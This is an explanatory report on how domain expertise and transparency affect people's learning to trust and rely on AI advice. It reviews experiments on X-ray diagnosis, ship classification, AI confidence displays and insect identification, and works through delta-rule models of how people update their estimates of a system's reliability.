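# How expertise and transparency affect learning to trust an AI system

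## How trust, expertise and transparency are defined and measured

People who take advice from an AI system have to learn when to follow it and when to overrule it. Suppose a radiologist and an emergency physician review the same chest X-ray, and an AI system gives both the same suggested diagnosis, with an arrow pointing to the part of the image it is based on. The radiologist has specialist training in reading X-rays. The emergency physician reads them too, often on nights and weekends when no radiologist is available, but has had little formal training in it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, put 223 physicians in roughly this position, 106 of them radiologists and the rest from emergency or internal medicine. Each reviewed eight cases. In a hospital, each would see hundreds over several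 months and gradually form a view of how good the system is.

The two questions are whether expertise changes how people learn to trust an AI system, and whether transparency narrows the difference. A radiologist who sees that a suggested diagnosis is wrong learns something about the system, while a physician who misses the error learns nothing or becomes more confident in it. Transparency means any information about how a system produced its advice, how certain that advice is, or where the system fails. An arrow on the scan, for example, might show an emergency physician what a radiologist would have noticed anyway, or it might only make the advice more convincing.

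*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the usual pattern as experts following AI advice too little and novices following it too much. The clinical evidence is more mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, covers 11 studies of whether clinicians followed AI advice. Experts followed it less often than novices in four of them, and the other seven showed no clear relation between expertise and following advice. Attitudes differed more consistently, with experts trusting the system less or finding it less helpful in four of five studies.

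### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude that a system will give good answers, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is whether the user follows the system's advice or overrules it. This distinction follows Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on cases from aviation, shipping and factory control. Lee and See took from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Because trust is an attitude, other factors can intervene before a user acts on it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

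Recent studies find a large gap between trusting an AI system and relying on it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI system and their tendency to follow it, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that tendency. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because asking it was socially easier.

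Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's abilities and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For a single piece of advice, over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

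A user's trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of case. Lee and See also ask how finely trust tracks differences in capability (resolution) and whether it is tied to particular functions and times (specificity). Suppose a system is right on 95 percent of rib fractures and 55 percent of small lung nodules, and the two come up equally often. A physician who expects it to be right 75 percent of the time on both has the average right but trusts the system too little on fractures and too much on nodules. Users may not notice such errors in their own trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* separates perceived calibration, a user's sense that their trust is appropriate, from actual calibration, and leaves open whether the two are correlated.

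### What counts as an expert

Domain expertise is knowledge of the task itself, such as reading X-rays or identifying insects. Tool experience is time spent using a particular AI system, and a first-year resident may have more of it than the head of department. General knowledge of AI is distinct from both. The three tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and point to the pilots' familiarity with automation. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the other physicians did, so comparing specialties alone would partly compare knowledge of AI.

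Studies also distinguish experts from novices in very different ways. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review a simulated insect classifier and counted anyone with at least one year of university coursework in entomology as experienced. Gaube and colleagues classified participants by medical specialty. Their non-experts averaged 10.8 years in practice and their radiologists 9.5, so classifying by years in practice would have produced different labels. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues grouped readers by years of experience in a mammogram experiment, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years. But everyone in that study was a radiologist, so its "inexperienced" readers would have counted as experts in Gaube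 and colleagues' X-ray study.

Some researchers measure expertise by asking people to rate their own skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* groups participants this way and makes no claim about their credentials. Credentials do not guarantee better performance on the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, after both groups had completed the same training module. Without AI help, the tutors were right 69.6 percent of the time and the others 71.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain, so it is hard to treat the two groups as high-skill and low-skill. Nourani and colleagues warn that "novice" means a student with basic knowledge in some papers and a member of the public with almost none in others. Here,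 a novice is a person with little or no domain expertise in the task studied.

### Kinds of transparency, and outcome feedback

An explanation is transparency about a single answer, such as the evidence behind it or the image region that influenced it. A confidence statement gives the system's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, without reasons. Information about known limits tells users where the system tends to fail, and they can receive it before their first case. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists onboarding about AI limitations among the methods researchers have tried for improving calibration.

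Unlike all of these, outcome feedback tells the user after the decision whether the advice was right. For example, in an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students chose vehicles for simulated missions with help from a recommender. One display showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle, which is an explanation. Some participants also saw a label, "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and had learned in training that the two labels meant 60 and 90 percent. After every mission, all participants found out whether the recommender had been right.

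Outcome feedback arrives too late for the current case and can only help with the next one. It also differs from an explanation in content. Lee and See describe trust as resting on performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Outcome feedback is evidence about performance, while an explanation is evidence about process. Inferring one from the other is risky because a wrong answer can come with a plausible account of how the system reached it.

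*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared how explanations and outcome feedback affect trust. Its 1,511 participants predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI prediction and could revise their own. The study measured the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a user's first prediction and the AI's that the user closes when revising. Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees the AI's 80 percent and settles on 60 percent has a weight of 0.5. The paper calls this behavioural trust, but it is what this report calls reliance. Feedback raised it more, and more consistently, than explanations did. Participants' accuracy barely changed in either case.

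Feedback may matter most to people who cannot check the answers themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an adviser only if they learned the true answers. Without those answers, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An expert who recognises an error gets feedback without being told the answer, which is one reason to expect experts and novices to learn differently from the same cases.

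Expertise may also affect what people gain from transparency. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theory paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguishes the information a system provides, how the user processes it, and the resulting mental model. Two physicians who see the same arrow on the same X-ray can form quite different mental models of the system.

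### Two users and 100 pieces of advice

Two rates describe how well a user tells good advice from bad. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the user accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the user rejects. The table applies both rates to two invented users who face the same 100 yes-or-no cases, 75 of which the system gets right.

| | Accepts everything | Selective |
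|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 75 | 66 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 0 | 16 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 88% |
| Correct rejection rate | 0% | 64% |
| Advice followed (of 100) | 100 | 75 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 82% |

When a question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so the selective user's accuracy is (66 + 16) / 100. A real diagnosis has many possible wrong answers, so a physician can reject a bad suggestion and still miss the disease.

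"Equalising" experts and novices through transparency could mean giving them equal trust, equal reliance or equal accuracy. The two users in the table could already have equal trust, since both may correctly believe that the system is right three times out of four and rate their trust at 5 on a 7-point scale. Their accuracy would still differ, at 75 percent for one and 82 percent for the other.

Making two users rely on a system equally can widen the gap in their accuracy. Suppose a warning about the system's limits leads the accepting user to follow only 75 pieces of advice, the same number as the selective user, but this user chooses at random which 25 to reject. About 19 of the rejected pieces will be correct and 6 will be wrong, which leaves about 56 correct pieces among those followed. The user's accuracy drops to (56 + 6) / 100, or 62 percent, and the gap between the two users grows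 from 7 points to 20.

Equal accuracy is the meaning that matters most to patients or customers, but it too can come about in a bad way. If a persuasive explanation leads the selective user to accept everything, both users score 75 percent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but rejection of wrong advice did not improve (40.0 percent without explanations, 37.7 percent with them). A higher hit rate alone may reflect only bias (a general tendency to agree) and no gain in sensitivity (the ability to tell right advice from wrong).

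These rates count a user as accepting correct advice even when the advice changed nothing, as when a radiologist who has already reached the right diagnosis sees the AI agree. Most researchers now ask participants for an answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers measure how often users who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often users who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* switched in only 10 percent of the first kind of case and kept their answer in 86 percent of the second.

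### What a full test needs

Comparing the dermatologists with the lay users in an earlier study cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The lay users switched to the AI's advice more often and kept their own answers less often, but they were sorting art by period, so the task and the stakes differed as well as the people. A full test would give both groups the same task and the same advice.

Measuring how transparency affects trust also requires researchers to vary transparency at random. When people are free to choose, their trust in the system affects whether they look at supporting information. One participant in *Show me the evidence* explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In data like that, people with low trust use the evidence more, and a reader could wrongly conclude that evidence lowers trust.

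A study has to include some wrong advice to distinguish appropriate trust from accepting everything. Gaube and colleagues gave only correct advice, which is defensible because they wanted to test an ideal case. They scored a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it, so a physician who accepted everything would have scored 100 percent.

Studying how people learn to trust a system requires measuring their trust repeatedly. One average per person can't show the learning rate, which is how far a single observed success or error moves a user's estimate of the system's reliability. Nourani and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every five images. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that logs calibration at each step. In its financial task, non-experts over-trusted the system at 20 of 27 steps and were never well calibrated, while experts were well calibrated at 8 of 18.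 These results are suggestive at best, because the testbed logged only 144 steps across all tasks and every session starts with under-trust by design.

Few studies come close to meeting all of these conditions. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers, and the reviewers note that how reliance develops over time remains under-explored. The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues meets more of the conditions than most. It compared tutors with non-tutors, showed every participant every type of display in a varied order, and gave wrong AI advice in a fifth of cases. With a bare AI label, tutors erred on 66.0 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and non-tutors on 75.5 percent. With written reasons added, the rates were 75.0 and 79.7 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed mainly because tutors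 followed more bad advice. It was wide again, at 71.8 and 83.9 percent, when highlighting accompanied the reasons, so the narrowing may not be robust. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning, because its results are averages over 20 cases per display and the first five pieces of advice were always correct, to keep early errors from putting people off.

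## Ship classification and the rate at which people learn reliability

Researchers rarely ask people about a system often enough to measure how fast they learn its reliability. In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser and estimated its reliability after every ship. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues (2024) fitted competing models of learning to the estimates of 240 of these students. The experiments show how to measure a learning rate and how much learning varies among people with similar backgrounds, but they cannot compare experts with novices because the participants were undergraduates taking part for course credit.

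### An estimate after every ship

Each ship appeared as a white circle on a chart of the sea, and the student used a set of rules to place it in one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. The student rated their confidence, saw the automation's classification, and accepted or rejected it. A feedback screen then showed the right answer next to the student's and the automation's. There, the student used a slider to estimate how likely the automation was to get the next ship right. The slider returned to 50 percent each time, so students could not leave their last answer in place.

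Students classified 120 or 160 ships under one of eight conditions. In one, the automation's reliability stayed at 75 percent throughout. In two others, it started at 60 or 90 percent and moved to 75 percent after 40 ships. In two more, it alternated between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships, starting high in one and low in the other. In the last three, it fell from 90 percent to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 ships and then recovered. Nobody warned the students about the changes.

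The automation's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so even an expert could not have predicted which ships it would misclassify. The feedback also revealed every error to everyone. Both choices remove advantages that an expert would normally have, so the task tests only how a person's estimate of reliability changes once the outcome is known.

### The delta rule

The simplest model that did well is the delta rule, which psychologists use for many kinds of learning from experience:

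new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. Suppose a student thinks the automation is right 90 percent of the time and then sees it make a mistake. The prediction error is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. A learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, and a rate of 0.3 lowers it to 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63.

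A correct answer would have changed the same student's estimate far less, by 0.01 or 0.03, because the student already expected it. People who think highly of a system will therefore react more to its errors than to its successes, even if they have no special dislike of errors. If a novice starts at 0.90 and an expert at 0.60, and both have a learning rate of 0.3, one error lowers the novice's estimate by 0.27 and the expert's by 0.18. An observer might conclude that the expert learns more slowly, when they differ only in their starting estimates.

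A fast learner adapts sooner when a system's reliability changes. If reliability drops from 90 to 30 percent, a person with a learning rate of 0.3 will, on average, estimate it at about 32 percent after ten ships, while a person with a rate of 0.1 will still estimate it at about 51 percent. But chance errors also shift the fast learner's estimate more. When reliability is steady at 75 percent, the fast learner's estimates typically stray from it by about 18 points (one standard deviation), compared with about 10 points for the slow learner. This is because the last five ships, a small sample, account for 83 percent of the estimate at a rate of 0.3, compared with 41 percent at a rate of 0.1.

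A high learning rate suits a system whose reliability changes often, while a low rate suits a stable one. If experts turned out to have lower learning rates than novices, that could be a sign of stubbornness or good judgement, depending on the system.

### A slow learner and a fast learner in one person

A model with a single learning rate did not describe the students well. Their estimates changed sharply after the most recent success or error, which implies a high rate, but also drifted slowly towards the true reliability over dozens of ships, which implies a low one. When Strickland and colleagues raised the rate enough to match the sharp changes, the model no longer fitted the slow drift.

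The two-kernel delta rule solves this by keeping two estimates. Both start at the same value and follow the delta rule, one with a low learning rate and the other with a high one. The person normally answers with the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one if the gap between them exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the system has changed.

In one of the alternating conditions, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 0.30. If both estimates start at 0.90 and the automation makes an error, the slow estimate falls to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The gap is just under the threshold, so the person still answers 87 percent. After a second error in a row, the slow estimate is 0.85 and the fast one 0.38. The gap is now well over the threshold, and the answer drops to 38 percent. If the automation classifies the next ship correctly, the fast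 estimate rises to 0.60, the gap narrows to about 0.25, and the answer returns to 85 percent.

In the model, the slow estimate hardly changed, though these answers alone might suggest that the person had stopped trusting the system and then trusted it again within three ships.

### Rival models

Strickland and colleagues compared the two delta rules with several other accounts of learning. One, a Bayesian model, treats reliability as a fixed quantity and gives every success and failure the same weight, however long ago it happened. With a neutral prior equivalent to one success and one failure, the model estimates reliability at 39/42, or 93 percent, after 38 correct answers in 40. If the true rate then falls to 55 percent for the next 40 ships, the estimate after those ships is still 61/82, or 74 percent. In delta-rule terms, the learning rate shrinks with every case, from about 0.02 after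 40 ships to less than 0.01 after 160. This suits a system whose reliability never changes, but it makes the estimate slow to reflect a change.

Three other models rely on memory. In one, the person recalls a single past experience, more often a recent one, and bases the estimate on it. In another, the person uses either the latest outcome or the average of all earlier ones. In the third, contingent sampling, the person looks for patterns. For example, if the automation was just right and then wrong, the person recalls what happened after earlier runs of right and then wrong. A further model assumes that people keep their estimate until the evidence shows that it is wrong, then form a new one from only the cases since the apparent change.

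The researchers scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the condition that alternated from a low start because of one student with an unusual pattern of answers, and came first when that student was excluded. The Bayesian and contingent-sampling models did poorly, mainly because they cannot reproduce the strong effect of the latest outcome.

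The table gives the average learning rates under the two-kernel rule and the share of students that rule described best. The shares leave out the 17 percent of students for whom no model was clearly best.

| True reliability over time | Slow rate | Fast rate | Two-kernel rule best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 60%, then 75% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 37% |
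| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 22% |
| 75% throughout | 0.01 | 0.44 | 26% |
| 90%, 30%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 17% |
| 90%, 50%, 90% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 48% |
| 90%, 70%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21% |

In every condition, the model that fit best overall was the best fit for fewer than half the students. The plain delta rule fit some students better, the memory models fit others better, and the model in which the learner waits for a break was the best fit for up to 37 percent. In the condition with the smallest drop, 47 percent were best fit by a model with no learning. Some of those students may not have been trying, but a brief fall from 90 to 70 percent is also easy to miss.

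These differences appeared among students at one university doing one task. Any comparison of experts with novices would need enough people to detect a group difference despite this variation, and an average learning rate for each group could hide differences in how its members learn.

### After a bad spell

Two of the three experiments come from Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, which also looked at whether students accepted the advice. Students who had been through a period of low reliability still gave lower estimates after the automation was working well again. A slow learning rate would produce this. At a rate of 0.03, about 30 percent of the gap between the old estimate and the new true reliability remains after 40 ships.

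Students accepted advice more often when they rated the automation's reliability above their own. Domain expertise could therefore affect how much people rely on a system without affecting how they learn its reliability. Suppose two people have both learned that a system is right 80 percent of the time, but one expects to be right 90 percent of the time alone and the other 60 percent. The first has good reason to overrule the system more often.

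Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability made people's estimates of reliability diverge from their behaviour, so a model of how people learn reliability does not fully predict when they will follow advice. Strickland and colleagues modelled only the estimates.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In the ship task, students had to learn one number. Many AI systems also provide transparency by showing how confident they are in each answer, and users have to learn how much to trust that confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this when the stated confidence is misleading.

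The researchers recruited 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged most numerous and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately, earning a one-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

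The AI was right half the time in every condition. With standard confidence, it was usually right when its confidence score was above 50 percent. The overconfident AI gave higher scores, so the best cutoff for telling right answers from wrong ones was 75 percent. For the underconfident AI, the best cutoff was 25 percent. In the reversed condition, the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high.

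| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence well enough to end up as accurate as those with the standard AI. With the overconfident AI, participants recognised only 38 percent of its wrong answers at first and 81 percent by the end. A perfect learner would have reached 97 percent accuracy, so participants could still have improved, but they had seen only 50 cases over about nine minutes.

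Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a version of the delta rule that updates two quantities. One is baseline trust, a person's general tendency to believe the AI. The other is sensitivity, or how much the AI's stated confidence affects that belief. The model works in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

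A stated confidence of 50 percent has log odds of zero, so how likely participants think the AI is to be right depends only on their baseline trust. Their baseline began at about 0.60, so they took a stated 50 percent as a 65 percent chance of being right. By the last trial with the overconfident AI, the baseline had fallen to −1.9, and they took the same 50 percent as a 13 percent chance.

Learning also depended on which outcomes were informative. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). These rates apply to log odds, so they cannot be compared directly with those from the ship task. But they suggest that a person may not have a single learning rate, because the same person could respond strongly to one system's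 errors and weakly to another's.

The reversed condition was much harder, with 44 percent of participants failing to reach 60 percent accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other conditions. Those who succeeded ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to read high confidence as a warning. The rest ended at about zero, apparently having stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without learning to treat it as a bad one. Successful learners changed their sensitivity about three times as fast as the others after correct answers and about 30 times as fast after wrong ones. This comparison is partly circular, because Li and Steyvers sorted people by how well they had learned and then found that the better learners learned faster. It also doesn't explain why some people were quicker.

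The experiment's results are encouraging for systems whose transparency is consistently too high or too low, provided that users get outcome feedback. The experiment couldn't test the effect of domain expertise, because the equal dots gave participants no way to use it.

### Which errors people notice

The delta rule counts every error as a zero, but errors differ in kind and in how noticeable they are. Several researchers have begun to vary both. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how exposure to a decision aid and the salience of its errors affect how accurately people estimate its reliability. Because users can overlook errors, two people with the same learning rate can reach different estimates from the same cases.

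*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to study the error bias of an imperfect decision aid. A warning system has an error bias if it errs mostly through false alarms or mostly through missed dangers. A single estimate of reliability doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a person can learn that a system is right 80 percent of the time and still need to know whether to doubt it when it gives a warning or when it doesn't.

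### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

People use the same AI system for many kinds of work, and its reliability on one task may not predict its reliability on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order, with ten cases each. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI decide, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

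People carried over part of their belief about the AI's reliability from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. A simpler analysis estimated 4 points, but the lower estimate is probably better because it accounts for some people being more optimistic about AI in general. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task affected starting beliefs only through what people believed by the end of that task.

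Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If a new assistant is very bad at grammar, it is reasonable to expect somewhat less of its travel plans until there is evidence about them. In this experiment, though, carry-over misled people because the AI's accuracy on each task was fixed in advance, so its mistakes in grammar were not evidence of how accurate it would be with pictures.

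Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. The researchers worked out the correct change for each person by first asking what that person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. They used the replies to calculate how much evidence the person's starting belief was worth. Suppose someone starts at 70 percent and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases. One wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or about 64 percent. At half the correct rate, it falls only to about 67 percent. People answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, which tends to make measured updating look weaker than it is, so the true shortfall may be smaller than half.

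This study looked at an earlier stage of learning than the ship experiments, which may explain why people reacted less than a Bayesian would in this study and more in the ship experiments. In the first ten cases, a Bayesian with little prior evidence should make large changes, and people made smaller ones. After 100 ships, a Bayesian who assumes a fixed reliability hardly responds to a new error, but the students still reacted to the latest outcome. People may vary their learning rate less than the Bayesian model does, so they would adjust too little at first and too much later.

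People in the experiment handed decisions to the AI more often when they believed it was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves, and each effect held after accounting for the other. Before any experience with a task, people who scored higher on a test of general trust in automation expected more of the AI, as did people who knew more about AI. Neither measure captures domain expertise. A professional editor who gave an AI assistant a grammar task would probably be both more confident in their own ability and better able to judge the assistant, but the experiment did not examine such people separately.

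### Do experts learn at a different rate?

No published study appears to have estimated a learning rate for domain experts. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people who have used a system for a long time become sure of how reliable it is, stop updating their view after every case, and revise it only when something seems badly wrong. This prediction is about experience with the tool, not domain expertise.

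The closest evidence on expertise comes from a two-stage experiment described in *Training and AI Aversion*, a seminar abstract from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. To create expertise, the researchers trained one group in a prediction task, while a control group got equal experience of the task but no training. The trained group gave AI advice slightly more weight overall. They also cut that weight more than the controls did after seeing the AI do badly, and raised it more after the AI had outperformed them. A matching trial registry entry, *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), lists investigators at Peking University and sets out both effects as hypotheses.

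Under the delta rule, this pattern fits a higher learning rate among the trained group. Their slightly higher starting point could explain their larger fall after a failure, but not their larger rise after a success, which it should have made smaller. The evidence is still indirect. The abstract gives no learning rates, and how much weight people put on advice also depends on how they rate their own ability. Being outperformed by an AI may lower a trained person's opinion of themselves as well as raise their opinion of the AI. Follow-up studies found that people reacted more strongly to failures than to successes, and that the reaction to failures spread to unrelated tasks, much as beliefs carried over in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The trained group had only had a training session, so the results may not apply to radiologists with ten years in practice.

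Studies of real professionals have tracked trust from case to case without estimating how much each outcome changes it. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged AI advice on 21 fictional patients and learned after each one whether the advice had been correct. It was wrong in 11 cases. Trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale from the first case to the last, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases. Overall, the clinicians accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected 16 percent of the correct advice.

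That pattern may reflect slow learning, but there are other explanations. Participants rated their trust in each recommendation, not in the whole system, so someone who had learned to doubt the AI could still give a plausible recommendation a high rating. Choudhury and colleagues also found that trust in one recommendation predicted trust in the next. This shows that ratings persisted, but it doesn't show how strongly people reacted to an error. The study had no novice group for comparison. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports better calibration among more skilled quiz players, but this could come from a better starting estimate as easily as from faster learning.

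Researchers could settle whether experts and novices learn reliability differently by running the ship task with both groups from the same trade, using cases from that trade and telling both groups every outcome. Any remaining difference in how far their estimates moved would then reflect how they learn. Without outcome feedback, the difference would also reflect the experts' ability to spot errors.

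## Insect identification and the ability to notice errors

In the ship experiments, a screen revealed every error, but many people who use AI systems can learn only from the errors they notice themselves. Nourani and colleagues studied this situation with people who knew a lot about insects and people who knew little. They repeatedly asked both groups how much they trusted the system as its accuracy changed.

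### Forty images and no answers

The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. The experienced group consisted of students and practitioners in entomology or related fields, while most of the novices were computing students. Each person reviewed 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals online. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly from an image classifier, and a blue overlay marking the parts of the image that supported the name. In fact, an entomologist on the research team had written the names and drawn the overlays. Of the 40 names, 19 were right, an accuracy of 47.5 percent. Some errors were easy to spot and others were hard, such as a metalmark butterfly labelled as a brown argus.

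For each image, participants rated whether the overlay was appropriate and how confident they were that the name was correct. After every five images, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7, which gave eight trust ratings per person. They never received feedback on whether the name was correct.

Everyone saw the same images. Half of each group saw all the correct names first and then all the wrong ones, and the other half saw the reverse.

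The order in which participants saw correct and incorrect names affected trust only among the experienced participants. Those who saw correct names first began with high trust, which fell as errors appeared, and their trust changed more than that of any other group. Those who saw errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly in the second half, even though the system was then always right. Their average trust was the lowest of the four groups. Among novices, neither average trust nor the change in trust differed significantly between the two orders.

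The experienced participants' comments fit this pattern. Of the 28 who saw correct names first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 described an increase. Another 11 wrote that they had distrusted the system throughout, and 5 wrote that their trust had fallen further. One participant noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but had already found its mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

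At the end, participants estimated how often the system had been right. Novices overestimated its accuracy in both orders. Experienced participants guessed too high or too low depending on the order they had seen.

### What a missed error does

A user without outcome feedback will usually count a missed error as a correct answer. If the user accepts all the correct answers too, the system will appear to have this accuracy:

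perceived accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Here, a is the system's true accuracy and s is the share of its errors that the user spots. The second term is the share of all answers that are wrong but look right. The table applies the formula to two invented users of the insect classifier, one who spots 90 percent of its errors and one who spots 20 percent.

| Share of names that seem right | Spots 90% of errors | Spots 20% of errors |
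|---|---|---|
| Among the 19 correct names | 100% | 100% |
| Among the 21 wrong names | 10% | 80% |
| Overall | 53% | 90% |

The overall figures show why novices might overestimate the system's accuracy so much. The other rows suggest why the order made so little difference to them. To the user who spots most errors, the system seems to go from nearly always wrong to always right, or the reverse. To the other user, it seems right at least four times out of five throughout, so that user has little change to react to.

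A novice could therefore revise their trust in the same way as an expert and still end up trusting the system far more, so we can't tell from the experiment whether experts have a different learning rate. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might behave like the experienced group if they could recognise the errors. The groups may also have differed in other ways. Most of the novices were studying computing, for example, and may have viewed AI more favourably from the start.

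The formula is too simple in one respect, because it never gives a figure below the true accuracy, and some experienced participants underestimated the system. They may have mistaken some correct names for errors. If f is the share of correct answers that a user wrongly rejects, the formula becomes:

perceived accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s)

A user who spots 90 percent of the errors but also rejects 20 percent of the correct names would estimate the classifier's accuracy at about 43 percent. Someone who has just seen 21 wrong names might well doubt a correct name for an unfamiliar species, though the experiment did not test this.

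The classifier's low accuracy also makes the two groups look more different than they would with a better system. In the simple formula, the gap between two users' estimates is (1 − a) times the difference in s. For the two users in the table, the gap is about 37 percentage points. If the system were right 95 percent of the time, it would be only 3.5 points. Both users would then judge the system's average performance fairly accurately, but one would still miss most of its errors.

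### Explanations that everyone saw

The overlays did not stop the two groups from diverging, even though participants were instructed to consult them when they didn't recognise an animal. One likely reason is that the entomologist marked the parts she would have used to identify the animal herself, so a wrong name could come with a sensible overlay. The overlay might highlight the pattern on a butterfly's wing, but a novice would still need to know which species has that pattern.

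The experiment can't measure the effect of these explanations, because every participant had them. Without the overlays, novices might have trusted the system less, or they might have missed even more errors. Nourani and colleagues also report that people tended to check the explanation when they noticed an error but not when the answer seemed right. If so, users who already suspect a mistake will look at explanations most, and novices will have less reason to look at them.

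### How much of the effect is a first impression?

Nourani and colleagues conclude that people with domain expertise form first impressions that affect their later trust. Their evidence includes the difference in average trust between the two experienced groups, but that difference would appear even if first impressions had no effect. Suppose an expert spots every error and sets their trust equal to the share of correct names so far. If the correct names come first, trust averages 80 percent over the eight ratings. If the errors come first, it averages 17 percent. In both cases trust ends at 47.5 percent, so the expert is not biased by what came first.

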